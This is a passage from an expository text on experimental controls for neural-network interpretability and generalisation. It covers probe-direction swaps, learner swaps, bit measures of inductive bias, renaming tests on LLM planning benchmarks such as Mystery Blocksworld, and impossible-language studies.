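The codebook test shows indirectly that stored information goes unused. A more direct test changes the information inside the network and checks whether the output changes too. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) applied such a test to networks that predict physical systems. One network predicted a pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00.

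The test works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the energy. Its weights, scaled to length 1, define a direction u in the hidden layer.
2. Choose a target state s and a donor state s′ with a different energy. Let h(s) and h(s′) be their hidden representations.
3. Replace the target's component along u with the donor's: h_new = h(s) + u · (u·h(s′) − u·h(s)).
4. Run the rest of the network on h_new and record the change in a chosen output.
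5. Repeat for many pairs of states and calculate the correlation τ between the change in output and the difference in energy.

A τ near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and a τ near 0 means the swap has no consistent effect. As controls, Liao and Cao repeat the swap along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled energies. Both controls should give a τ near 0.

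For the next-state prediction, τ was −0.01, although the probe could read the energy perfectly. Liao and Cao then trained a new output on the same frozen hidden layer to predict how far the pendulum swings before turning back, which depends on its energy. With this output, τ rose to 0.97. They found the same contrast in other systems and in Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid-flow model with 158 million parameters. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can read.

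If the network stores the energy in several directions, the swap changes only one and leaves the other copies intact, so a low τ does not prove that the energy is unused. A high τ can also be uninformative. Total momentum, for example, is a sum over the predicted velocities, so shifting its direction tends to shift the prediction whether or not the network uses momentum to calculate it. In such cases τ on the next-state prediction was far from zero, including a value of −0.71. Liao and Cao therefore separate out quantities that are linear in the output. Without an untrained baseline, the perfect probe score for the pendulum is also weak evidence of learning.

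A model's use of the information predicted its generalisation better than a probe's ability to read that information did. Liao and Cao compared models from which a probe could read the target quantity with an R² of 1.00. The models' accuracy outside the training distribution still differed by up to a factor of 7.2, and it correlated at 0.97 with a τ-based score for use of the quantity. The correlation does not prove that using the quantity caused the better generalisation, since whatever led a model to use it may have helped in other ways too.

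The same test would suit a network that names the shape linked to the colour even though a probe can read the true shape. The experimenter would take a red square and replace the part of its representation that the shape probe reads with the corresponding part from a red triangle. They would then do the same for colour, using the part from a blue square. If only the colour swap changes the network's answer, the network probably has the shape available but does not use it.

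## Changing the learner while the information stays fixed

If a network does not use shape information that a probe can read, an experimenter can train a different network on the same pictures, split the same way into training and held-out cases. If the replacement correctly names the shapes in all twelve held-out combinations, the pictures and the four training combinations contained enough information for that learner, so the original network must have failed because of its own inductive bias.

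If the replacement also fails, the result is much less informative, because information may be missing or the two learners may share a bias, like the three architectures that all classified by colour in the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues. Both learners must fit the training data, and the experimenter should tune each separately. A pretrained replacement would spoil the control because it adds information learned from other data.

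Even an untrained replacement can bring in information through its design. In the extreme case, a programmer could write a learner that always ignores colour. It would generalise perfectly from the four training combinations, but only because the programmer already knew which rule was right. A successful swap therefore shows that the data were sufficient given the new learner's built-in assumptions. It does not show whether anyone could have chosen those assumptions without knowing the answer.

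The experiment with collages of a digit and a photograph did not keep the information fixed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* describes how the researchers found the activation functions that steered the network towards one half of the collage. Each function is a line with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights, and an outer loop then moves the points to improve the network's score on validation pictures in which only one half of the collage predicts the label. The activation function thus carried information that the ambiguous training set lacked. The effect also wore off with enough training, and the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler half.

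Testing a new learner on other tasks helps show how specific its built-in information is. The same researchers learned activation functions for 22 arithmetic tasks, such as addition modulo 27, and tested every function on every task. Functions learned for a single task averaged 54.0% accuracy across all 22, compared with 19.9% for ReLU, the standard function. Most of what the learned functions contributed must therefore suit this kind of arithmetic in general.

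### Units that compare two inputs

In *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, Kopparti and Weyde (2019) varied many parts of a learner on a version of the identity task. The task was to decide whether two binary vectors of length n were equal. Half of the pairs were equal, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The basic network had one hidden layer with ReLU activation, and training accuracy averaged 100%.

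Their main change was to add difference units, which they call differentiator-rectifier units. Each one compares the digits at the same position k in the two vectors:

d_k = |x_k − y_k|

The weights leading into these units are fixed. All n units are 0 exactly when the vectors are equal, so a weighted sum is enough to solve the task:

s = b − Σ_k w_k d_k

If b is positive and every w_k is larger than b, then s is positive for equal vectors and negative for all others. In "early fusion", the difference units join the input units and feed into the hidden layer. In "mid fusion", they join the hidden layer and feed into the next layer.

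| What Kopparti and Weyde varied | Plain network | Early fusion | Mid fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector length, from 2 to 100 | 48–55% | 62–67% | 100% |
| Hidden units, from 10 to 100 | 45–51% | 61–65% | 100% |
| Test vectors also appear in unequal training pairs, in both positions | 52% | 87% | 100% |
| Hidden layers, from 1 to 5 | 55% rising to 61% | 65% rising to 73% | 100% |
| Sigmoid or tanh activation instead of ReLU | 55% rising to 58% | 65% rising to 69% | 100% |
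| Digits coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 | 55% rising to 58% | 65% rising to 69% | 100% |

Vector length, width and extra exposure to the test vectors made no significant difference to the plain network. Depth, activation function and digit coding each helped a little, but combining five layers, sigmoid activation and the −1/1 code gave only 58% accuracy, so the gains were not cumulative. The abstract gives 61% as the maximum without difference units, but the plain network reached up to 68% on vectors of length 10 when trained on 95% of the data. Mid fusion reached 100% accuracy with only 10% of the data.

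The small gains deserve caution, although Kopparti and Weyde report them as statistically significant. They measured the gains on vectors of length 3, for which only eight equal pairs exist. A plain network with one hidden layer of ten units scored 55% in the depth experiment and 50% in the width experiment, and this difference of five percentage points is almost as large as the whole effect of depth.

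The plain network could have computed the differences itself, since

|x − y| = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Two ReLU units are enough to compare each pair of positions, so vectors of length 3 need six hidden units, and even the smallest network had ten. The network could therefore represent the comparison without the difference units, which removed the need to learn which positions to compare. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair the positions of two vectors of length 10, so by choosing the right pairing the designers supplied log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8 bits, of information.

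Deciding whether one vector is the reverse of the other requires comparing different pairs of positions from those the extra units compare. On this task, the plain network scored 50% and mid fusion only 58%, so extra units evidently help little if they compare the wrong positions. For parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), the scores were 51% and 62%. But mid fusion raised accuracy from 77% to 100% on deciding whether the digits add up to at least three, where it is less obvious why comparing positions should help.

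Early fusion is equivalent to giving the network the differences as additional inputs, because the difference units have nothing to learn. It is therefore close to an oracle input, yet these networks usually scored only about 65%. Moving the same units one layer later raised the score to 100%. An experimenter who tried only the oracle input might have concluded that the training data were inadequate.

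How well difference units work also depends on the input code. With one-hot letters, the difference unit for an unseen letter Y is 0 for every training word, so its outgoing weight never changes. The word YZ then activates two difference units whose outgoing weights are still random, and the network has learned nothing that would mark the word as bad. Binary vectors avoid this problem because every position differs in some of the training pairs. With one-hot letters, the designer could make all difference units share one outgoing weight, but that would supply even more information about the rule.

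### Counting inductive bias in bits

The 21.8 bits cover only one design decision. The measure by Boopathy and colleagues covers a whole task. It is based on the share of hypotheses fitting the training data that also generalise, so its result depends on which hypotheses we count. The shape rule required 24 bits when every labelling of the grid was a candidate, but it requires 1 bit if the only candidates are "answer by colour" and "answer by shape".

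Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, make this dependence explicit. They draw hypotheses h from a stated distribution p_h, for example networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The bias needed to reach an average test loss of at most ε is

I(ε) = −log₂ P(average test loss of h ≤ ε), with h drawn from p_h

The table compares their estimates with the 2023 ones, which were approximate upper bounds. The candidates for the 2023 estimates were all functions that do not vary very rapidly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

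| Task | Upper bound, 2023 | Smooth functions from a Gaussian kernel, 2024 | Trained neural networks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.48 × 10¹⁶ bits | 2,568 bits | 37.6 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 × 10³² bits | 2,670 bits | 327.3 bits |

For MNIST, choosing neural networks over kernel functions accounts for about 2,530 bits of the required inductive bias. In Omniglot, the learner sees one example from each of five classes and has to classify a new handwritten character. The same choice lowers the requirement there only from 2,857 to 1,925.6 bits, because nothing in a plain network's design makes its answer depend on which example the new character resembles.

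To obtain the figures for neural networks, the researchers trained 100 networks, fitted a chi-squared distribution to their test errors, and calculated how rarely this distribution would produce an error as low as the target. A requirement of 37.6 bits corresponds to about one network in 200 billion. That is a very long extrapolation from 100 networks, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

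Setting ε to a model's own test error in the same formula gives the bias that the model supplies. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Boopathy and colleagues calculate 0 bits for a fully connected network, 67.5 for AlexNet and 507.1 for DenseNet, a much deeper convolutional network. A score of 0 means that random networks from the comparison set did better than the model. AlexNet also scores 0 bits on CIFAR-10, but in 2023 Boopathy and colleagues had estimated its contribution there at 2.709 × 10³² bits. Such figures are comparable only if they are calculated with the same hypothesis space.

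These bits also restate the model's test error on another scale. The researchers took the error rates from earlier publications and approximated the squared error as one minus the accuracy. Two models with the same error get the same number of bits, even if one succeeds because of its architecture and the other because of additional training data. The measure can therefore show how unusual a model's success is within a chosen hypothesis space, but finding out which part of the learner produced that success still requires a controlled swap.

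### Comparing pairs of representation and probe

A learner can also change through its representation. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, treat a representation and a probe as a single model, and measure how well this model's assumptions suit the task. Let τ be the texts, π their correct labels, R the representation and P the type of probe, including a probability distribution over its possible settings before training. The Bayesian evidence for the pair is

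p(π | τ, R, P) = ∫ p(π | f) p(f | R(τ), P) df

where f stands for the probe's outputs. The integral is the average probability that probes of this type give to the correct labels before they have learned from them. A probe type that is too simple gives the labels a low probability because it cannot produce them. One that is too flexible also gives them a low probability because it spreads its bets over too many other labellings. For each representation, the researchers choose the probe type with the highest evidence, so they don't have to compare all representations through the same probe.

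In the coloured-shapes example, a model that assigns equal probability to all 4¹⁶ labellings of the grid gives the correct one a probability of 2⁻³². A model that divides its probability equally between the colour rule and the shape rule gives it 1/2, so the evidence favours the second model by 31 bits. But if we calculate the evidence from the four training combinations alone, a model that puts all its probability on the colour rule and one that puts it all on the shape rule both score 1, because the two rules predict the same labels. Evidence calculated from data that fit both rules therefore cannot show whether a model is biased towards the wrong one.

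Immer and colleagues applied the method to 28 language tasks, including tense, case and parts of speech in several languages. Random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. The best probe for a random representation was always linear, and the researchers suspect it just predicted the most common class. Arbitrary codes, which give a word the same random vector every time it occurs, did better because a probe could associate each word with its usual label.

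This result is weaker than it may seem because the random representation was fresh noise for every data point, so it contained no information, unlike the output of an untrained encoder. Immer and colleagues call it nonsensical for random representations to do as well as trained ones. They are right about noise, but these results don't show how untrained encoders would compare.

For two of the sentence tasks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and RTE (whether one text entails another), the pretrained representations were only slightly better than noise. The researchers suggest that averaging the vectors of all the words in a passage may have made the representations ineffective. The low scores don't show whether the averaging removed the necessary information or left it in a form that was hard to learn from.

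### Testing how a pretrained model extrapolates

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, infer a model's inductive bias from how it extrapolates. Their inductive bias probe tests a pretrained model against a postulated world model, which specifies a set of states and assigns each input to one of them. For inputs with a finite number of states and yes-or-no labels, the procedure is as follows:

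1. Create many small datasets. In each one, give every state a random label, so that all inputs in the same state share it.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
3. Collect every copy's predictions for the same held-out inputs.
4. For pairs of inputs in the same state, measure how often a copy gives both the same prediction. This is the bias towards respecting state.
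5. For pairs in different states, measure how often it gives them different predictions. This is the bias towards distinguishing state.

Both measures are necessary because a model that always gives the same answer treats inputs with the same state alike but fails to distinguish between different states. The researchers rescale the scores so that 0 corresponds to an uninformative model and 1 to a perfect one. When states and outputs are continuous, they compare the distances between the model's predictions with the distances between the predictions of an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state.

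With the coloured shapes, the states would be the four shapes, and each small dataset would assign random labels to the four training combinations. A network biased towards colour gives a red square the label of the red circle and a green square the label of the green triangle. Because the labels are random, these two agree half the time, so the network's rescaled bias towards respecting shape is 0. The method can detect a preference that the Bayesian evidence did not reveal on the same four combinations, because it uses predictions for held-out cases.

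In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

The postulated state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities used in Newtonian mechanics. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each labelled with a linear function of the state, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

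They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance. When they replaced the transformer with a simple nearest-neighbour method that was given the true state, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

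The oracle had an unfair advantage because it received each planet's mass directly. The transformer could not infer the masses from the positions, since a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass and the simulation left out the pull between planets. Two checks suggest that this missing information does not explain the failure. For the formula search, the researchers included two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so only the distance varied within an orbit. They also pretrained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which it should be possible to infer from their motion. Its inductive bias was still poor, and the formula found was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

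Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to a simpler task and varied the learner. An agent moves along a line of five positions, and the model sees only its steps (left, right or stay). The state is the agent's current position. They trained five architectures to predict the next step, then compared them with untrained copies after fine-tuning both on the same small datasets. The table shows three of the architectures. The LSTM and Mamba-2 both update an internal memory at each step.

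| Architecture | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, pretrained | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |

After pretraining, each model's top prediction for the next step was always legal, so this standard test could not distinguish them. But the LSTM's extrapolations followed the agent's position much more closely than the transformer's did. Since the models had learned from the same kind of data, the difference must come from the architecture or from how well the training procedure suited it.

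Pretraining can be useful even when the scores are low. In the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board, pretraining left the transformer's score for respecting state almost unchanged (0.708 before, 0.703 after) and lowered its score for distinguishing state from 0.843 to 0.624. But it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on a larger task that depends on the board, judging which player has more pieces.

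A low score also does not show which rule the model prefers, so the researchers have to propose and test other candidates. For Othello, they suspected that the models group boards by their legal next moves, because predicting moves was the pretraining task. The transformer scored 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 when the legal moves were the same. The other four architectures showed the same pattern.

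## Renaming and reordering tests for language models

Vafa and colleagues trained their own models, so they knew what data the models had learned from. Most large language models are trained on data too vast, and often too secret, for an experimenter to be sure that a test case is new. But the experimenter can still control the prompt. In a renaming test, they replace the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary codes and compare the model's scores on the two versions. The score on the ordinary version stands in for performance on training cases, which an outsider can't measure.

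Planning problems suit renaming tests well. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into a goal state, and a program can check every step. The names of the actions don't affect which plans work.

### One renamed action

In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. PlanBench, a collection of tests that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, print the prompts for both versions. The action "pick up" changes as follows:

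| | Ordinary version | Renamed version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up a block | attack object |
| Must be true beforehand | the block is clear, the block is on the table, the hand is empty | province object, planet object, harmony |
| Becomes true | the hand is holding the block | pain object |
| Becomes false | everything in the second row | everything in the second row |

The other names change in the same way. For example, "block C is on top of block A" becomes "block C craves block A", and the steps "unstack block C from on top of block A, put down block C" become "feast block C from block A, succumb block C". Any plan for one version translates word for word into a plan for the other.

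These two prompts differ in more than their names. The ordinary one explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the renamed one lists the facts that must hold before and after each action. The renamed prompt also still calls the objects blocks, which is a hint. A difference in score could therefore come partly from the phrasing. Experimenters can avoid this by writing both versions in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation whose layout doesn't depend on the names.

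Renaming also has to be consistent. In *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026), the classical planner Fast Downward, a search program that ignores the meanings of names, solved all the Blocksworld variants in which the goal and the actions shared a vocabulary, but none of the problems in a variant where the vocabularies did not match. Inconsistent renaming removes information that the solver needs, so a failure on such a variant would not count against a language model.

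### Scores on eight planning domains

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested language models on eight domains from an international planning competition, written in PDDL. The domains include Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers between floors. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each domain, 360 in all, and made an obfuscated copy of each task by replacing all names of actions, objects and relations with random strings. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validation program checked its plans. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

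| Solver | Standard names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the comparison, solved only slightly fewer tasks when names were replaced with random strings, and it still nearly matched the classical planner. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks, but it had solved few with ordinary names because the tasks are hard. Some Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks. On puzzles with only four blocks, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 92% with ordinary names and 18% in Mystery Blocksworld, so its zero in the larger test doesn't mean that it can't solve any puzzles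 with unfamiliar names.

A model can still recognise a problem when the tasks are new and the names are random. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain from its structure alone, for instance by noticing that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. It did this in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. Recognition doesn't seem to explain the model's resilience, because it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the four domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the other four. If recognition were the explanation, the loss should have been far larger in the domains it did not identify.

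Some changes of this size are probably luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with the standard names, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner tasks, although the renaming should hardly have helped.

### Gibberish and misleading words

Random strings take away helpful meanings. English words with unrelated meanings do the same, but they can also lead the model astray. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers), on the four-block puzzles with 20 sets of replacement names. Some of the results were:

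| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the ordinary names | 0.96 |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 0.65 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 0.48 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 0.33 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 0.29 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 0.07 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 0.05 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 0.05 |

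Invented words such as "flixate" give the best estimate of what happens when meaning is absent. QwQ-32B scored a further 24 percentage points lower with "open" and "close" than with invented words, which is a rough measure of interference from the words' usual meanings. In the set that starts with "release", the words mean nearly the opposite of the actions they stand for, since "release" stands for pick up and "grasp" stands for put down.

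Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words that form a coherent story of their own, such as gardening terms, are the hardest to reinterpret. But a set of cooking terms scored 0.27, about the same as the invented words. Each set also had its own replacements for words such as "clear" and "on the table", so the action words may not explain all of the difference.

The random strings in the second row failed as a control because QwQ-32B explicitly recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back. Its reasoning took about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other sets. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained some version of Mystery Blocksworld. An experimenter who had not read the reasoning might have taken 0.65 as evidence that the model plans well with meaningless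 symbols.

### Plan length, names and token counts

A drop in score is easier to interpret if the experimenter shows that the problems have not become harder. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) defines structural difficulty as the length of the shortest plan. It compares this length with h_add, a classical estimate that can be computed without solving the problem. h_add assumes that actions never make a true fact false, and adds up the estimated number of actions needed to reach each part of the goal. Its rank correlation with the shortest plan length was 0.894 in Blocksworld and 0.923 in Mystery Blocksworld. Neither measure depends on what the names mean.

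Debnath and colleagues then gave the language model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names with meaningless tokens each time.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer. Its additional failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point.

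With only 40 problems, the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows are wide and overlap slightly (52.0% to 79.9% and 26.3% to 55.4%). A paired test would use the data better, because only problems whose outcome changes are evidence about the effect of the names. If the model lost 11 problems and gained none, a result at least as lopsided would occur by chance in about one experiment in a thousand, compared with about one in ten if it lost 24 and gained 13, which is the same net loss. An experimenter should therefore record the outcome of each problem under both sets of names.

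Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how interpretable the names are, but some of it could come from the length of the prompt and the plan. Meaningless names often split into more tokens than common words, which makes both longer. In this experiment, Qwen 2.5-72B could write at most 2,048 tokens, and an answer that broke off in the middle of an action would have counted as a failure.

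Output limits matter for reasoning models too. Renaming raised the average length of QwQ-32B's reasoning from 3,633 to 16,186 tokens, with a limit of 24,576. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, conclude that neither very long inputs nor high perplexity (text to which the model assigns low probability) was the main reason for the failures they studied.

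The experimenter can choose new names with the same number of tokens as the old ones, and report how often answers reach the limit. Reassigning the existing names to different actions would match the tokens exactly, as reassigning codes does for a network trained from scratch, but the reassigned names would mislead a pretrained model. A sound test needs both invented names and familiar names with the wrong meanings, because neither set controls for everything.

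### What a drop in score shows

The renamed prompt still defines every action, and a classical planner solves it as easily as the original. The input therefore determines the answer, so missing information cannot explain the drop. Either the model relied on what it had learned about the familiar names, or it could not carry out the necessary computation with unfamiliar symbols, or both, since familiar names may reduce the computation the model needs.

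A translation test helps to show whether a model fails because it doesn't understand the symbols or because it can't plan with them. Obadinma and Zhu replaced the names in simple planning tasks with random English words. On Blocksworld, the success rate of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.89 to 0.56 and that of o4-mini from 0.92 to 0.44. They also searched for vocabularies that caused more failures, which lowered the rates to 0.33 and 0.40 respectively. When asked, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the everyday meanings of most symbols in these harder vocabularies, and it then planned well on tasks rewritten with its own translations.

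DeepSeek-R1 could therefore extract the meanings from the prompt when asked, but it did not use them well while planning. Similarly, in the codebook experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, models failed to apply definitions they could recite. The translated task gave DeepSeek-R1 both familiar names and an extra round of computation, so the test doesn't show which helped more.

The models may be failing at something other than planning itself. In another condition, they had to write a program to find the plan. With random English names, DeepSeek-R1's success on Blocksworld still halved, from 0.72 to 0.36. Since the program does the searching, much of that loss must have come from turning the renamed rules into code. The loss was smaller on a simpler task, fetching a key and unlocking a door, where success with the same method fell only from 0.98 to 0.93.

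### How renamed actions change inside a model

If a model works out the new meanings as it reasons, its internal representation of "attack" should come to resemble that of other names for the same action. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this in QwQ-32B as follows:

1. Collect many reasoning traces, the text that the model writes before its answer, for each set of names.
2. At regular points in the traces, average the model's representations of an action's name over the preceding 100 tokens.
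3. Subtract the average over all the actions in the same set, so that only what distinguishes this action remains.
4. Compare the result with the same action under other names and with different actions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Different names for the same action became more similar during reasoning, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens, while different actions remained less similar. The model QwQ-32B was developed from showed nearly the same changes when it read QwQ-32B's traces. The ability therefore existed before training for reasoning, which led the model to write texts long enough to use it.

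Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether the changes affect the answers by mixing representations from late in successful traces into an early part of new ones, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Accuracy rose, most of all with representations averaged over all sets of names. For the set that starts with "attack", the gain was up to 11 percentage points. In the early layers, even random vectors helped, which fits the idea that the original meanings of the words interfere.

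The evidence that the model uses these representations is suggestive but not strong. The gains for individual sets are the best of four layers, each tested on about 100 puzzles, so choosing the best layer has probably inflated them. In a smaller run, vectors for the wrong actions raised accuracy in the later layers about as much as the right ones did, so some of the benefit may come from something all the actions share. Subtracting the refined representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones, with an uncertainty of about 1 point.

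### Reordered text

Another way to disguise language is to keep the words and change their order. Researchers usually train a small model from scratch in these experiments, so they again control the training data. They call the reordered text an "impossible language" if its order follows rules that no human language uses, such as reversing every sentence from a certain word onwards. They then test whether the model learns natural text more easily than the reordered text.

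The usual measure is perplexity on new text. A model with an average loss of h bits per token has a perplexity of 2^h, so lower perplexity means better predictions. Comparing perplexities on natural and reordered text is fair only if the reordering is reversible. A reversible reordering loses no information, so a natural sentence S and its reordered version T have the same entropy, H(T) = H(S). Any difference in perplexity must then come from the learner and the amount of training.

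Random shuffling breaks this equality. Suppose a sentence has n different words and the experimenter draws a new order for every sentence. Then

H(T) = H(S) + log₂(n!) − H(S|T)

where H(S|T) is the remaining uncertainty about the original order. If five words have only one sensible order, H(S|T) is 0 and shuffling adds log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits. That is 1.4 bits per word, enough to multiply even an ideal predictor's perplexity by 2.6. Shuffling can also destroy meaning. The words of "the earth revolves around the sun" also make "the sun revolves around the earth", and once they are shuffled, nobody can tell which sentence they came from.

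| Reordering | Reversible? |
|---|---|
| Reverse the whole sentence | yes |
| Reverse everything after a marker | yes |
| Swap neighbouring words in pairs | yes |
| Swap the first and third words | yes |
| Use one fixed random order for all sentences of the same length | yes |
| Draw a new random order for every sentence | no |

Only the reversible reorderings are matched controls. A high perplexity on randomly shuffled text would be expected from any learner.

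### The dispute over impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models cannot explain how humans acquire language, because they learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) challenged this by training GPT-2, a small early language model, on English and on several altered versions of it. According to *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025), Kallini and colleagues reported that perplexity stayed lower for English throughout training, and concluded that the model is biased towards natural language without any built-in knowledge of grammar.

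Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that only two of the altered versions of English were much harder to learn than English itself. One consisted of random shuffles, which leave no order to learn. The other used a different fixed order for each sentence length, so the model had to learn many rules. GPT-2 learned several of the other versions almost as easily as English.

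The fixed orders are reversible, so they pass the test for a matched control. But the objection still has force, because the rule takes a lot of information to specify. A separate random order for every length up to 20 words requires about 519 bits (the sum of log₂(n!) for n from 1 to 20), whereas "reverse the sentence" is a single short rule. A learner could therefore struggle with the fixed orders because they are complicated rather than unnatural.

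Ziv and colleagues extended the comparison to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They used six rule-based alterations: the five reversible ones in the table and one that moves a marker from just after each verb to three tokens later. Where an alteration required markers, they added the same ones to the natural text, which kept the number of tokens equal. GPT-2's average perplexity was lower on the natural version in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892).

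The even split hides differences between the alterations. GPT-2 did better on the natural text in eight of nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when it reversed whole sentences or swapped the first and third words. In the remaining 27 comparisons, it did better on the natural text 16 times. These counts also give a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and many of the learning curves nearly coincided.

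Ziv and colleagues also found that perplexity varied more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder than the other languages in every version. So GPT-2's perplexity does not separate possible languages from impossible ones. Their training differed from that of the 2024 experiments in tokenisation, amount of data and learning-rate schedule, and they accept that such choices could change the results. If so, a small difference in perplexity is weak evidence for or against an inductive bias.

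A bias towards nearby words might explain much of the pattern. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, whereas applying a random order fixed for each sentence length scatters them. Ivan's results with shuffled photographs suggest something similar, since a fixed shuffle of the pixels harmed only the network that detects patterns among neighbouring pixels.

### Larger models

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how many per cent higher each model's perplexity was on altered English than on the matching natural text.

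| Model | Reversed after a marker | Fixed order for each length | New random order each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9.9 | 58.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 5.5 | 21.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.7 | 22.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.9 | 17.0 | 39.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammatical structure and can learn impossible languages nearly as well as natural ones, provided the meaning can still be recovered after reordering. The contrast between the last two columns supports the distinction between reversible and random reordering. The gap narrowed from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest for the fixed orders but widened for the random ones. Random order hurts a better model more because that model gains more from natural word order.

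The claim about size needs caution. For the fixed orders, the gap did not shrink between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the whole improvement came with the largest model, which still had a gap of 17%. GPT-2 is also a poor starting point for the comparison, because Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the larger models after ordinary pretraining on natural text. Those models had already learned English and had to learn only the reordering, so the difference between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 reflects both size and earlier training. The simplest reordering does not even require a large model, since GPT-2's perplexity on fully reversed English was only 1.1% higher than on the natural text.

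## Combining the controls into a verdict

Most single controls, like the comparison between GPT-2 and the larger Qwen2.5 models, are consistent with more than one explanation. An experimenter can narrow the choice by running several controls on the same task and comparing the results with those expected under each explanation.

### The order of work

1. State the intended rule and the split. Write the rule in terms of the task variables, note whether the held-out cases contain new items or only new combinations, and calculate what rival rules would score on the training and held-out cases.
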